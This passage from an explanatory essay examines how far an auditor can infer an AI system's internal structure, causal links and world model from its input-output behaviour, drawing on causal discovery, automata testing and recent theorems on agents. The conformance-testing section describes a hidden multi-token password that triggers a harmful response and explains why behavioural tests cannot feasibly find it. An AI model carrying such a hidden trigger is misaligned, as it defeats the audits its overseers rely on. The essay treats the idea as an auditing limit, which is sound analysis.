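Parallel paths make the problem worse. Uhler and colleagues consider a graph in which one variable influences eight others, which all influence a tenth, much like an input, a hidden layer and an output. Their lower bound implies that at least 64% of the possible arrow strengths violate the assumption at λ = 0.001, compared with at least 0.9% for a ten-variable tree, which has no parallel paths. Requiring every arrow to be strong greatly reduced the violations in trees but made hardly any difference in graphs with many parallel paths, where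 even strong effects can cancel.

These percentages depend on how the researchers sampled the arrow strengths. A distribution with more weak arrows would produce more failures. Training doesn't sample a network's weights at random, so the percentages aren't estimates for real AI systems. But they do undermine the argument that strong faithfulness is safe to assume because exact cancellation is so unlikely.

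Weaker assumptions can also give uniform guarantees. Spirtes and Zhang's *k-triangle-faithfulness* applies only to sets of three variables that are all adjacent, and it requires a strong arrow to produce a correlation in proportion to its strength. But the method determines the direction of fewer arrows, according to *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (2023).

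Engineers often have a simpler remedy because they know the order in which a system computes things. Uhler and colleagues point out that if the order is known and there are no hidden causes, an auditor can test each arrow directly without assuming faithfulness. In the credit-scoring example, an auditor who knew that the network computes the income estimate before the score would account for income and easily find the direct effect of −5.9.

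### Choosing a structure with limited data

An auditor choosing between structures can fit each one to part of the data and test its predictions on the rest. A structure *underfits* if it predicts both parts badly. It *overfits* relative to another if it fits the first part better but predicts the second part worse, because its fit includes chance fluctuations in the first part.

Ansanelli and colleagues explain how the dominance order shortens this search by letting one comparison eliminate many candidates. If a structure underfits, so does every structure it dominates. If a structure overfits relative to another that it dominates, so does every structure that dominates the first.

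Whether a more flexible structure overfits depends on what the constrained structure requires. If it requires an equality, such as an independence, a finite sample will almost always depart slightly from that equality, and the flexible structure can fit the departure. If it requires only inequalities, overfitting arises only when the true distribution lies close to the boundary they set.

The constrained structure can also predict better even though it is false. Suppose a real arrow produces a correlation of ρ, and we score predictions by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Leaving out the arrow lowers the expected score by about ρ²/2 per prediction, while estimating its strength from n samples lowers it by about 1/(2n). Including the arrow therefore improves predictions only if ρ is larger than about 1/√n. With 2,500 samples, that threshold is 0.02, so an auditor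 who wanted the best predictions would leave out a real arrow with a correlation of 0.01, but that would be a poor reason to tell a regulator that the arrow doesn't exist.

### Should auditors prefer constrained structures?

Judea Pearl argues that a more constrained structure deserves more credibility if it fits the data, because there were fewer ways to make it fit after the fact. For example, suppose the hiring model picks the man in exactly 500 of 1,000 cases. This result has a probability of 2.5% if the true rate is exactly half, but only 0.1% if every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely beforehand, so it favours the more constrained hypothesis by 25 to 1.

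But this advantage depends on which other rates are considered. If they all lie between 49% and 51%, the data favour "exactly half" by only about 1.07 to 1. The good fit is strong evidence against large biases but almost none against small ones. Similarly, data that fit a graph without a certain arrow may be strong evidence against a strong link there, but not against a weak one.

A better reason to start with the constrained structure is that the auditor can correct the choice later. If the constrained structure can't produce the true distribution, enough data will refute that structure, and the auditor can move up the dominance order. An auditor who started with the dominating structure would never find data that refuted it but not the constrained one. Genin and Kelly describe a method of this kind for a sequence of zeros and ones. Until a one appears, the method assumes that every digit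 is zero. It is right in the limit, but it never verifies that a one will not appear.

This justifies the constrained structure as a working assumption, and only if the data would eventually reveal a mistake. If a language model's text perfectly copied a hidden conclusion, passive data would never reveal the mistake, so an auditor who only observed the model would never reject the text-only hypothesis.

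## How much internal machinery does input-output behaviour fix?

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore asked what an experimenter could learn about the internal states of a sealed machine by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs. Moore's machines have finitely many states and no randomness. In a *Mealy machine*, a variant common in software testing, the current state and the input together determine both the output and the next state. A computer running a program without randomness fits this description, but even 1,000 bits of memory allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) states.

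Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify an unknown machine, because some other machine would always give the same outputs in that experiment but respond differently to a further test. If the longest run in the experiment has 1,000 inputs, we can build such a machine by giving the original a counter that changes its output at input 1,001.

An experiment can also destroy the information it is meant to find. Suppose a machine has three states, A, B and C, and two buttons. Button x lights a lamp only if the machine is in A, button y lights it only if the machine is in B, and either button then puts the machine in A. One of the buttons can tell any two given states apart, but only the first press is informative, and it may not be enough to identify the starting state. With two copies of the machine in the same state, the experimenter could press x on one and y on the other, and engineers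 can usually copy software.

### A limit on the number of states

If an experimenter can restart the machine and knows that it has at most k states, a finite set of tests is enough to determine how it will respond to any sequence of inputs. This is because any two such machines that ever respond differently do so within 2k − 1 inputs. To prove this, we can list the states of both machines together, at most 2k in all, and group them by their responses to each possible input. We then split the groups by responses to sequences of two inputs, then three, and so on. If one more input splits no group, longer sequences won't split any either. If the machines ever differ, the first input creates at least two groups, and there can be at most 2k, so the splitting ends by input 2k − 1. For a machine with at most three states and two possible inputs, 32 runs of five inputs each are enough.

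*Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) addresses the practical version of this problem. A tester has a specification and wants a *k-complete* set of tests, meaning that any machine with at most k states passes them all only if it behaves as specified. The number of *extra states* is k minus the number of states in the specification, and it measures the tester's uncertainty about the machine's internal structure.

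The number of tests needed grows quickly with the number of extra states. Suppose the specification has one state and always gives the same harmless response. A machine with 20 extra states could have a hidden password of 21 inputs. Each correct input moves it one state further, a wrong one sends it back, and the last correct one triggers a harmful response. With two possible inputs there are about 2.1 million passwords, and a complete set of tests has to try them all. A language model may accept 100,000 different tokens (words or pieces of words), so even a three-token password, which needs only two extra states, has 10¹⁵ possibilities.

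### The smallest machine with a given behaviour

Suppose a chat assistant answers every message until it receives a second rude one, and then never answers again. We can work out what it has to remember by listing possible message histories and asking how it would respond to the next message after each.

| Messages so far | If the next is polite | If the next is rude |
|---|---|---|
| none | answers | answers |
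| polite | answers | answers |
| rude | answers | silent |
| rude, polite | answers | silent |
| rude, rude | silent | silent |

Two histories are equivalent if every continuation gets the same responses after both. Longer continuations reveal no further differences here, so there are three classes: histories with no rude messages, with one, and with two or more. These classes are the states of the smallest machine with this behaviour. To find the next state, we take any history in the current class, add the new message and see which class the result belongs to. The choice of history doesn't matter, because equivalent histories remain equivalent when the same message is added to both.

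John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the general theorem in 1957, for machines that accept or reject strings of symbols. A finite machine can produce a given behaviour exactly when the number of classes is finite, and the smallest such machine has one state per class.

Every machine that behaves like the assistant has to keep the three classes apart. If "polite" and "rude" led to the same state, the machine would respond the same way to a further rude message in both cases, unlike the assistant. A larger machine can make extra distinctions. For example, it might also record whether the number of polite messages is odd or even, which would give it six states, or store every conversation in full. Merging the states that respond alike turns any of these machines into the three-state one. The auditor can therefore learn from behaviour that the assistant keeps track of rude messages, but not whether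 it also keeps a transcript.

### Counting the values of a hidden mediator

A hidden mediator of unlimited size leaves no trace in the relation between a system's input and its action, but a small one can. Suppose the simulated mouse reaches a junction with three corridors, one of which is blocked. It never takes the blocked corridor, and it chooses between the other two at random:

| Blocked corridor | Takes left | Takes middle | Takes right |
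|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Middle | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Right | ½ | ½ | 0 |

The developer claims that only a yes-or-no signal M connects the part of the network that sees the blocked corridor x to the part that chooses the action y. If M has k possible values, then

P(y | x) = Σₘ P(m | x) P(y | m).

This makes the table the product of a matrix with k columns and a matrix with k rows, so its *rank*, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most k. The table's determinant is ¼, which isn't zero, so its rank is 3 and the developer's claim is false. Zjawin, Wolfe and Spekkens (2021), in *Restricted Hidden Cardinality Constraints in Causal Models*, use the same pattern of probabilities to rule out a two-valued common cause.

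A clumsier mouse might need only a yes-or-no signal. Suppose its probabilities are (0, 0.2, 0.8) when the left corridor is blocked, (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) when the middle one is, and (0.8, 0.2, 0) when the right one is. The middle row is the average of the other two, so the matrix has rank 2. The network could send "yes" when the left corridor is blocked, "no" when the right one is, and either signal with equal probability when the middle one is.

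Rank gives only a lower bound on the number of values. Zjawin and colleagues show that the exact minimum is the *nonnegative rank*, the smallest number of distributions that can be mixed, with no negative weights, to make every row. *Probability matrices, non-negative rank, and parameterizations of mixture models* (2009) gives a matrix with rank 3 and nonnegative rank 4. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a robot is told to go northeast, southeast, southwest or northwest, and moves at random in one of the two compass directions named in the instruction. The northeast and southwest rows add up to the same total as the other two, so the rank is 3. But a three-valued signal between instruction and move would not be enough, because four of the possible moves each need a different signal value: north for northeast, east for southeast, south for southwest and west for northwest. If any two of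 these shared a value, the robot would sometimes make a move that its instruction doesn't allow.

Information theory gives another bound. According to *Entropic Inequality Constraints from e-separation Relations in Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2021), the entropy of the hidden variable is at least the mutual information between the variables it separates. If each corridor is blocked equally often, the first mouse's choice carries about 0.58 bits of information about the blocked corridor. A yes-or-no signal can carry one bit, so this bound, unlike the rank, does not rule out such a signal.

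As with a claim of exact independence, finite data can refute the claim that two values are enough but cannot confirm it, because an arbitrarily small change to the probabilities can raise the rank.

The same reasoning applies to machines that respond at random. The machine's state mediates between the history so far and the later responses, so if the machine has k states, the table of probabilities for each continuation after each history has rank at most k. In practice the method suits narrow channels, such as a flag that a safety filter passes to the rest of a system. A layer of 1,000 on-off units has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values, and no table of measured probabilities could be large enough to rule it out as the mediator.

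### Block's lookup-table machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses using a lookup table. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one side responds sensibly throughout. Each time a judge types a message, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line. In a smaller version, the programmers write just one reply to each thing the judge might say, perhaps imitating a particular person.

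The machine would respond sensibly to anything the judge typed, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He accepts that Martians with mechanisms quite different from ours could be intelligent, but argues that looking up other people's replies is not the right kind of process.

Philosophers still disagree about whether the table would lack intelligence. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that programmers needn't write the replies themselves. An automatic procedure might convert a working computational model of a mind into the table, and anyone who credited the model with mental states should then be willing to credit the table with them. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour,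 rather than its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Even if either objection is right, the table and the original model are different processes, and behaviour within the hour doesn't reveal which is running.

A more practical reply, which McDermott attributes to Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, is that the table would be too large to exist. If each word in a conversation had only ten plausible successors, there would be 10⁸⁰ conversations of 80 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. McDermott also describes a related proposal by Dowe and Hajek that a program should pass only if it is of reasonable size, which would force it to compress its information about the world.

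If the system's size is limited, the auditor needs very few tests to rule out a lookup table, provided the system's designers can't predict them. There are 10⁴⁰ pairs of numbers with up to 20 digits. A table with room for 10¹⁵ sums has a 1 in 10²⁵ chance of containing a randomly chosen pair, so a single correct answer is strong evidence that the system isn't just looking up sums. But the auditor still can't tell whether the system adds one digit at a time or in blocks of five, because both methods fit in a small program.

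Speed can rule out some compact methods as well. A program can add up the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time or calculate n(n + 1)/2. If it gives the right total for n = 10³⁰ within a second, it isn't adding them one at a time. Differences in response time can also be evidence of the method used. McDermott notes that Block's table would have to store a delay for each reply, because a person would probably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. A system could defeat this test by copying those delays, but it couldn't answer faster than its own method allows.

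### When the function fixes the weights

An auditor who knows the architecture of a neural network has far fewer hypotheses to consider than one who admits every possible program. In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved that the function computed by a simple kind of network almost completely determines its weights. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, presents the theorem for a network with one input x, one output and h hidden units:

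f(x) = d + Σᵢ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ).

Unit i has an incoming weight bᵢ, a bias cᵢ and an outgoing weight aᵢ, and d is a constant. Swapping two units along with their weights doesn't change f. Nor does reversing the signs of a unit's a, b and c, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Sussmann proved that no other change to the weights leaves f the same, provided the network is *irreducible*. A network is reducible if any of these holds:

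- a unit has an outgoing weight of zero;
- a unit has an incoming weight of zero;
- two units have the same b and the same c;
- one unit's b and c are the negatives of another's.

The proof uses the fact that tanh curves with positive b are linearly independent of one another and of constants, provided no two share both b and c. If two irreducible networks compute the same function, we can reverse signs until every b is positive and then subtract one network from the other. The resulting weighted sum of tanh curves and a constant equals zero everywhere. Because the curves are linearly independent, every unit in one network must cancel an identical unit in the other. An irreducible network with ten hidden units therefore has 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent settings of its weights, which differ only in the order and signs of the units.

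Sussmann also showed that a network is reducible exactly when fewer hidden units could compute the same function, so irreducible networks resemble the smallest machine with a given behaviour. The behaviour of a reducible network leaves more of its weights undetermined. For example, two units could together compute 2 tanh(3x + 1) with outgoing weights of 1 and 1, 0.5 and 1.5, or any other pair that adds up to 2. A network with randomly drawn weights has zero probability of being reducible, but Farrugia-Roberts notes that training may favour reducible networks. Even in an irreducible network, if two units have almost the same b and c, shifting outgoing weight from one to the other barely alters the outputs, so an auditor with imprecise measurements can't determine their separate outgoing weights.

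Other architectures allow different weight changes that leave the function the same. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights has no effect on the function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) notes that some ReLU networks also have hidden symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling. In *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks*, Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) report that the question of which weights give the same function is settled for tanh and other sigmoid-shaped activations, but that there are only partial results for ReLU. They settle it for networks with one hidden layer and generic polynomial activations, and for deep networks whose polynomials increase in degree from layer to layer.

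Language models rely on *attention*, in which each token's new value is a weighted average over tokens, with weights determined by a table of scores for pairs of tokens. In January 2026, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* still described how far input-output behaviour fixes the parameters of deep, non-linear attention as an open problem. In October, Konda (2026) solved it in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* for a stack of attention layers with one set of scores each and no other layers between them. For almost all parameter values, the function fixes the matrix behind each layer's scores and the combined effect of the matrices that transform the averages. It doesn't fix the query and key matrices separately, because only their product affects the scores.

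One exception arises when a layer makes all the tokens identical. Any weighted average of them is then the same, so the scores in later layers have no effect. In Konda's three-layer example, input-output testing cannot reveal even whether the matrix used to compute the third layer's scores is zero.

Even when the function fixes the scores, their effect may be too small to measure. Suppose the input tokens differ from their average by about ε. Konda shows that the leading effects of the first four layers on the average output are of order ε², ε⁶, ε¹⁸ and ε⁵⁴, because each layer greatly shrinks the differences that reach the next. For ε = 0.1, the fourth layer's effect is of order 10⁻⁵⁴, while standard 64-bit arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits. These rates apply to nearly identical tokens. Unlike Konda's model, language models usually add each layer's input to its output, so their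 deeper layers may be easier to detect.

An auditor may be able to learn something about a network's activations without recovering its weights. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under standard assumptions, the final-layer activations of two models with identical behaviour are the same up to an invertible affine transformation, such as a rotation, a stretch or a shift. So if a property can be computed from one model's final layer with a linear formula, it can be computed from the other's with another linear formula.

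### What known weights leave open

The developer can often give the auditor the weights, so the auditor doesn't need to infer them. The weights determine how every unit responds to every input, and what would happen if someone changed a unit's activation. But they don't determine what to call the quantity a unit computes, and several accounts of what a network is doing can fit the same network.

Suppose a unit in the maze network has an activation of 1.0 when cheese is in view, 0.6 for a yellow ball, and 0 for everything else. The auditor can calculate these numbers from the weights. One engineer calls the unit a cheese detector that wrongly responds to yellow balls. Another calls it a detector of yellow objects that responds most strongly to cheese. They agree about every activation and every intervention but disagree about whether the response to yellow balls is an error.

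## What does competent behaviour reveal about a system's world model?

Input-output tests can show what information a system's choices depend on, even though they often can't show how the system computes those choices. If a delivery robot takes the quickest route every time, even when bridges close, its choices must reflect where the roads and bridges are, whatever mechanism it uses to choose.

Richens and Everitt point out that a theorem Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970 shows only that some optimal controller of a system is a deterministic function of the system's state. People often read the theorem as proof that any good controller must have a model of the system it controls. But the function could be trivial, since a controller that did the same thing in every state would qualify.

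More recent theorems reach a stronger conclusion by assuming a more competent system, one that either copes with many changes to its environment or can pursue many different goals. In a signature table for these theorems, each row is a candidate environment, each column is a policy, and a tick means the policy would perform well in that environment. A policy with ticks in very different rows reveals little about its environment. The theorems give conditions under which a policy has ticks only for environments close to the true one.

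### Adapting to a changed environment

Suppose a dispatch system decides each day whether a courier goes by bicycle or by van. The better choice depends on rain and traffic, which the system can't observe beforehand. The auditor knows how many points each choice would earn:

| Conditions | Van's advantage over the bicycle |
|---|---|
| Dry, clear roads | +1 |
| Dry, traffic jam | −1 |
| Rain, clear roads | +3 |
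| Rain, traffic jam | +1 |

The auditor doesn't know how rain and traffic affect each other, and the system outputs only "bicycle" or "van". Richens and Everitt show how to recover the relationship from these choices, if the system chooses optimally whenever someone announces a change to the environment.

The auditor first announces that tomorrow will be dry. If jams occur on 20% of dry days, the van's average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the system chooses the van. Next, the auditor announces a dry day with a lottery over traffic. With probability q, traffic will take its usual course, and otherwise there will be a jam. The van's average advantage is now 0.6q − (1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.625. By trying different values of q, the auditor finds that the system switches from bicycle to van at 0.625, and can calculate the 20% jam rate from this. Nobody has to control the weather, because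 the auditor only needs to know what the system would choose.

If jams occur on 60% of rainy days, changing "dry with the usual traffic" to "rainy with the usual traffic" in the lottery moves the switch to about 0.36. The auditor concludes that rain affects traffic. Similar lotteries that fix the traffic show that the chance of rain is the same with and without a jam, so traffic doesn't affect rain.

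The general procedure works backward from the *utility*, the score that the system maximises. Once the auditor has the probabilities for the utility's direct causes, they can recover the probabilities for whatever influences those causes, and so on. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the same intuition for why the theorem holds. A system that controls the utility despite all sorts of disturbances has to take account of the utility's direct causes and of whatever influences them.

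According to the 2024 theorem, a system's optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that influence the utility. A *local intervention* fixes a variable or changes it by a rule that depends only on its own value, such as adding two degrees to the temperature. The theorem holds for almost all tasks. The exceptions include tasks in which a variable affects how widely an outcome varies but not its average, and the score depends only on the average. The variable then never affects the best choice, so its effect can't be inferred from the system's choices.

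This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, by which passive data almost never determine what interventions would do, because a policy that performs well under every intervention already contains information about interventions. A system trained only on passive data generally can't acquire such a policy unless the data happen to identify the causal structure.

### Imperfect choices and other conditions

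Real systems make mistakes, so suppose the dispatch system can lose up to 0.1 points on average compared with the best choice. On dry days it might then switch anywhere between q = 0.56 and q = 0.69, so the auditor could estimate a jam rate anywhere from 11% to 27%. On rainy days the estimate could be anywhere from 44% to 73%. These ranges don't overlap, so the auditor can still tell that rain affects traffic. If jams occurred on only 25% of rainy days, the ranges would overlap and the auditor could miss the link.

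Richens and Everitt prove that for small losses the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the loss, and that the recovered graph may omit weak causal links. They also ran the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables, and measured how the accuracy of the recovered graph and probabilities depended on the loss.

The theorem makes the strong assumption that the system does well under every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable, including variables it can't observe. Richens and Everitt compare the system to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment, and has to assess their risks without retraining. Like the dispatch system, the doctor knows what has changed. Knowing this makes the task easier, so the theorem also applies to systems that adapt without that information.

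The auditor also has to know the utility function, because the same switches would imply different jam rates under a different table of points. The best choice must also differ between environments, because if sending the van were always best, the system could choose well without knowing anything about traffic.

Finally, the 2024 theorem covers only tasks in which the system's decision doesn't influence the variables that determine its score, as when the choice of vehicle in the example affects neither the rain nor the traffic. Such tasks include classification and forecasting but exclude most robotics. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to systems whose actions change their environment, such as a factory robot that moves around and transforms products.

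### Pursuing many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The environment has finitely many states, its transition probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent can see which state it is in. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "go to the shelf, then pick up the box", and its *depth* is the number of subgoals. A goal may also include alternatives, and completing any one of them is enough.

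Suppose a warehouse robot's grip succeeds with an unknown probability p. An auditor gives it an either-or goal:

- turn left, then attempt ten grips and succeed at most k times; or
- turn right, then attempt ten grips and succeed more than k times.

The robot can't influence how the grips turn out, so it only decides which way to turn. If p = 0.3, the probability of at most two successes is 38% and the probability of at most three is 65%. A robot that maximises its chance of success will therefore turn right when k is 2 and left when k is 3. It would switch at the same point for any p between about 0.26 and 0.35, so the auditor learns that p is in this range. The auditor needs to see only the first turn, so the robot doesn't have to grip anything.

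The theorem also covers imperfect agents. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to some maximum depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.5, the robot may bet on the less likely outcome if that outcome is at least half as likely as the other, so in the example the robot could switch at k = 2, 3 or 4.

Each attempt adds two subgoals, one for getting into position and gripping and one for the result, and the turn adds one more. Fifty attempts therefore make a goal of depth 101. For a maximum depth of N, the theorem guarantees that the estimate p̂ satisfies

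|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((N − 1)(1 − δ))).

| True probability | Depth | Failure rate | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 10,001 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0 | 0.014 |

Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must encode an accurate model if this failure rate holds for deep enough goals. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. In the last row, the possible error is larger than the event's probability, so the agent might behave as if the event never happens, which matters to an auditor worried about rare accidents.

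The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to the maximum depth, but for each transition probability, the proof uses only as many either-or goals as there are attempts. An auditor who cares about a few critical transitions can therefore test only those.

### One-step goals

The bound is uninformative for goals of depth one. Richens and colleagues show that this limitation is not specific to their method. They prove that the policy of a *myopic* agent, one that is optimal for every goal concerning only the next state, puts no limits on any individual transition probability.

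The proof uses an environment where all actions have the same effect. Every choice is then optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any probability of reaching a given state. A myopic agent's choices can still reveal how actions rank by their chance of success. If a robot uses a suction grip rather than a claw to lift a box on the next step, the suction grip is at least as likely to work, but the choice doesn't show whether the grips work 1% or 99% of the time.

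Longer goals reveal more because the first action can show which later outcome the system predicts is more likely. The robot's turn to the left or right didn't affect the grip, so the auditor could use the turn to compare the grip's chances of success and failure. A one-step goal has no separate action to use this way, because its only action is the one whose effect is in question.

### An experiment with 20 states

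Richens and colleagues tested the extraction in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They used simpler goals that offered a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. For example, if a grip works 90% of the time, 21 successes in a row are slightly more likely than a single failure, but 22 are slightly less likely. An optimal robot would therefore choose the successes when the run is 21 long and the failure when it is 22 long, and observing that switch would reveal the success rate to within about a third of a percentage point.

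They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each length of training. The average errors in the recovered transition probabilities were:

| Training steps | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 100 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 5,000 | 0.082 | 0.046 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Increasing goal depth beyond about 100 did not reduce the error further, but longer training did. Most of the remaining error therefore probably came from what the agents had learned, not from the extraction.

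None of the agents met the theorem's conditions, because each failed completely at some goals. The extraction still worked because their average failure rate was low, so the method looks more practical than the theorem alone would suggest. But the agents were built to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can recover a model an agent already has, using only the agent's choices. It doesn't test whether agents trained without an explicit model acquire one.

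### Why new environments reveal more than new goals

Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. The extra knowledge is about variables that change at the same time.

In the dispatch example, suppose it rains on 30% of days. With the jam rates above, rain and a jam coincide on 18% of days, rain and clear roads on 12%, dry weather and a jam on 14%, and dry weather and clear roads on 56%. An agent that only pursues goals in this environment can plan well with these four numbers, which fit a graph in which rain causes jams and one in which jams cause rain equally well.

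Now suppose the city clears the roads for a day. If rain causes jams, the chance of rain remains 30%. If jams caused rain, it would fall to 18%, the share of clear-road days on which it rains. A system needs the correct graph to choose well after such a change, and its choices in the auditor's lotteries will reveal which graph it uses. No set of goals can reveal this while the environment stays the same, because an optimal policy for one graph is also optimal for the other.

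Goal-directed agents need some causal knowledge. The transition probabilities describe what follows each action, and an agent that confused correlation with the effects of its own actions would plan badly. Richens and colleagues leave open how much such agents need. They suggest there may be a ladder of abilities to match Pearl's ladder of causal questions, with each ability requiring a different amount of causal knowledge.

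### Randomized agents and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and can always see the state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

If an agent randomizes its choices, the auditor has to find out which way it turns more often. The failure rate also has to be below one half. A robot that tossed a coin for every either-or goal would bet on the likelier outcome half the time, so it would achieve at least half the best possible chance of success. Its failure rate would be at most 0.5, but the auditor could learn nothing about the grip from its turns.

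The guarantee is weaker for non-deterministic agents. For a probability of 0.5 and goals of depth 101, the largest possible error is about 0.11 with no failures and 0.18 with a failure rate of 0.4, compared with 0.07 and 0.09 for deterministic agents.

Cifuentes also proves that the auditor can use goals with only two alternatives, such as a run of successes or a run of failures. A goal like "at most 25 successes in 50 attempts" has a vast number of alternatives, one for each permitted order of successes and failures. With two-alternative goals and a deterministic agent whose failure rate is below one half, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, where n measures the length of the runs. This is faster than the 1/√n rate in the original bound.

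Surprisingly, the result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that moving at random is an optimal way to complete these goals, since a random walk eventually visits every state as often as necessary. The agent only has to think about its first action, which is a bet on how the later attempts will turn out.

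This makes the extension less relevant to realistic agents than it sounds. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know any of the transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if the agent had to finish quickly, because random wandering would no longer be good enough.

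### Is such broad competence realistic?

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to the assumption that one failure rate holds for all goals. They consider deterministic agents whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal. They prove that if such an agent isn't optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, possibly a very deep one, on which the agent does worse than that rate allows.

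Small mistakes can compound in this way. An agent with 95% of the best possible chance of completing a single step has only 0.6% of the best possible chance of reaching a goal that requires 100 such steps in a row. So we can't assume that a fixed failure rate will hold at ever greater depths, and the guarantee of an arbitrarily accurate model applies to few real agents. But this objection doesn't refute the theorem for a fixed depth, such as 101, or affect the observation that the proof needs only a small set of goals.

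Lu and colleagues prefer to certify one transition at a time. They point out that a web agent's success may depend on a single step, such as logging in, and that errors about pages it never needs to visit may not matter. For a certified transition with n repetitions and a failure rate below one half, they prove that the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ).

If p = 0.5 and n = 50, this comes to about 0.01 with no failures and 0.04 with a failure rate of 0.1. With a failure rate of 0.4, it rises to 0.55, which is too large to be useful. Longer goals reduce only the first term, so they can't make up for a high failure rate, unlike in the 2025 theorem.

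The certification algorithm also takes the true transition probability as an input, and certifies a transition only if the agent's choices are consistent with that probability. An auditor can use the algorithm to check whether an agent's choices match a known environment, but not to learn about an unknown one.

### Encoded models and used models

The theorems show that a competent policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model of the environment. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that this doesn't show the agent uses such a model, for example to plan.

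An agent in the 20-state environment could simply follow a list. The environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. With 50 attempts per goal, the auditor needs at most 50 either-or goals for each combination, or 100,000 in all. The list could store the best first move for each of these goals, along with directions from every state to every other. The agent would then do as well as possible on every goal the auditor used, and the auditor could recover all the transition probabilities from its first moves. But the agent would never predict the result of an action before choosing it. Someone else could have worked out the moves when they wrote the list.

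A list that covered every goal would be too large to exist, like Block's lookup table. By Cifuentes's count, this environment has on the order of 10⁶⁰⁸⁰ goals of depth up to 101 with just two alternatives. But an agent without such a list might choose moves by compact rules and never simulate what would happen next. To find out whether it does, the auditor would probably need access to the agent's internals, as in the experiment that overwrote a taxi model's position signal.

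Showing that a model is encoded is still an achievement. Researchers often look for world models by training a probe, a small program that predicts features of the environment from a network's activations. Richens and colleagues note that it can then be unclear whether the model comes from the network or the probe. Their algorithm avoids this problem because it involves no training, works the same way for every agent, and gets all its information about the transition probabilities from the policy. But the goals refer to states that the auditor has to list, so the method can't show whether the agent itself divides the world into those states.

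Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, observes that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model, although learning a policy doesn't necessarily involve explicit world modelling. The theorems support the claim that broadly competent agents have an implicit model, but they don't show that the agents have a separate part that makes predictions.

### The agent's own beliefs

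The extraction recovers the true transition probabilities because the theorem assumes the agent does well in the true environment. An auditor may care more about what the agent itself expects, especially where those expectations are wrong.

Suppose the warehouse robot's grip works half the time. Given goals with 50 attempts, a robot that maximised its chances would switch from right to left at k = 25, but this one switches at k = 40. If we assume it chooses well according to some internal model, the success rate in that model must be about 80%. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent has a model and performs nearly optimally by that model's predictions, the same algorithm recovers the model with the same error bound.

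This added assumption is weaker than those of older results such as Leonard Savage's, which derive an agent's beliefs and utilities from its preferences only if those preferences meet strict rationality conditions. It still assumes that the agent has a model and chooses consistently with it. Richens and colleagues point out that one can fit beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random, so a good fit alone doesn't show that the agent has learned anything.

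The robot that switches at k = 40 might have an accurate estimate of its grip and a fault that makes it turn right too often. It would then make the same turns as a robot that overestimates its grip. The algorithm could also miss knowledge that a probe of an agent's activations would find, if the agent knows its environment well but plans badly.

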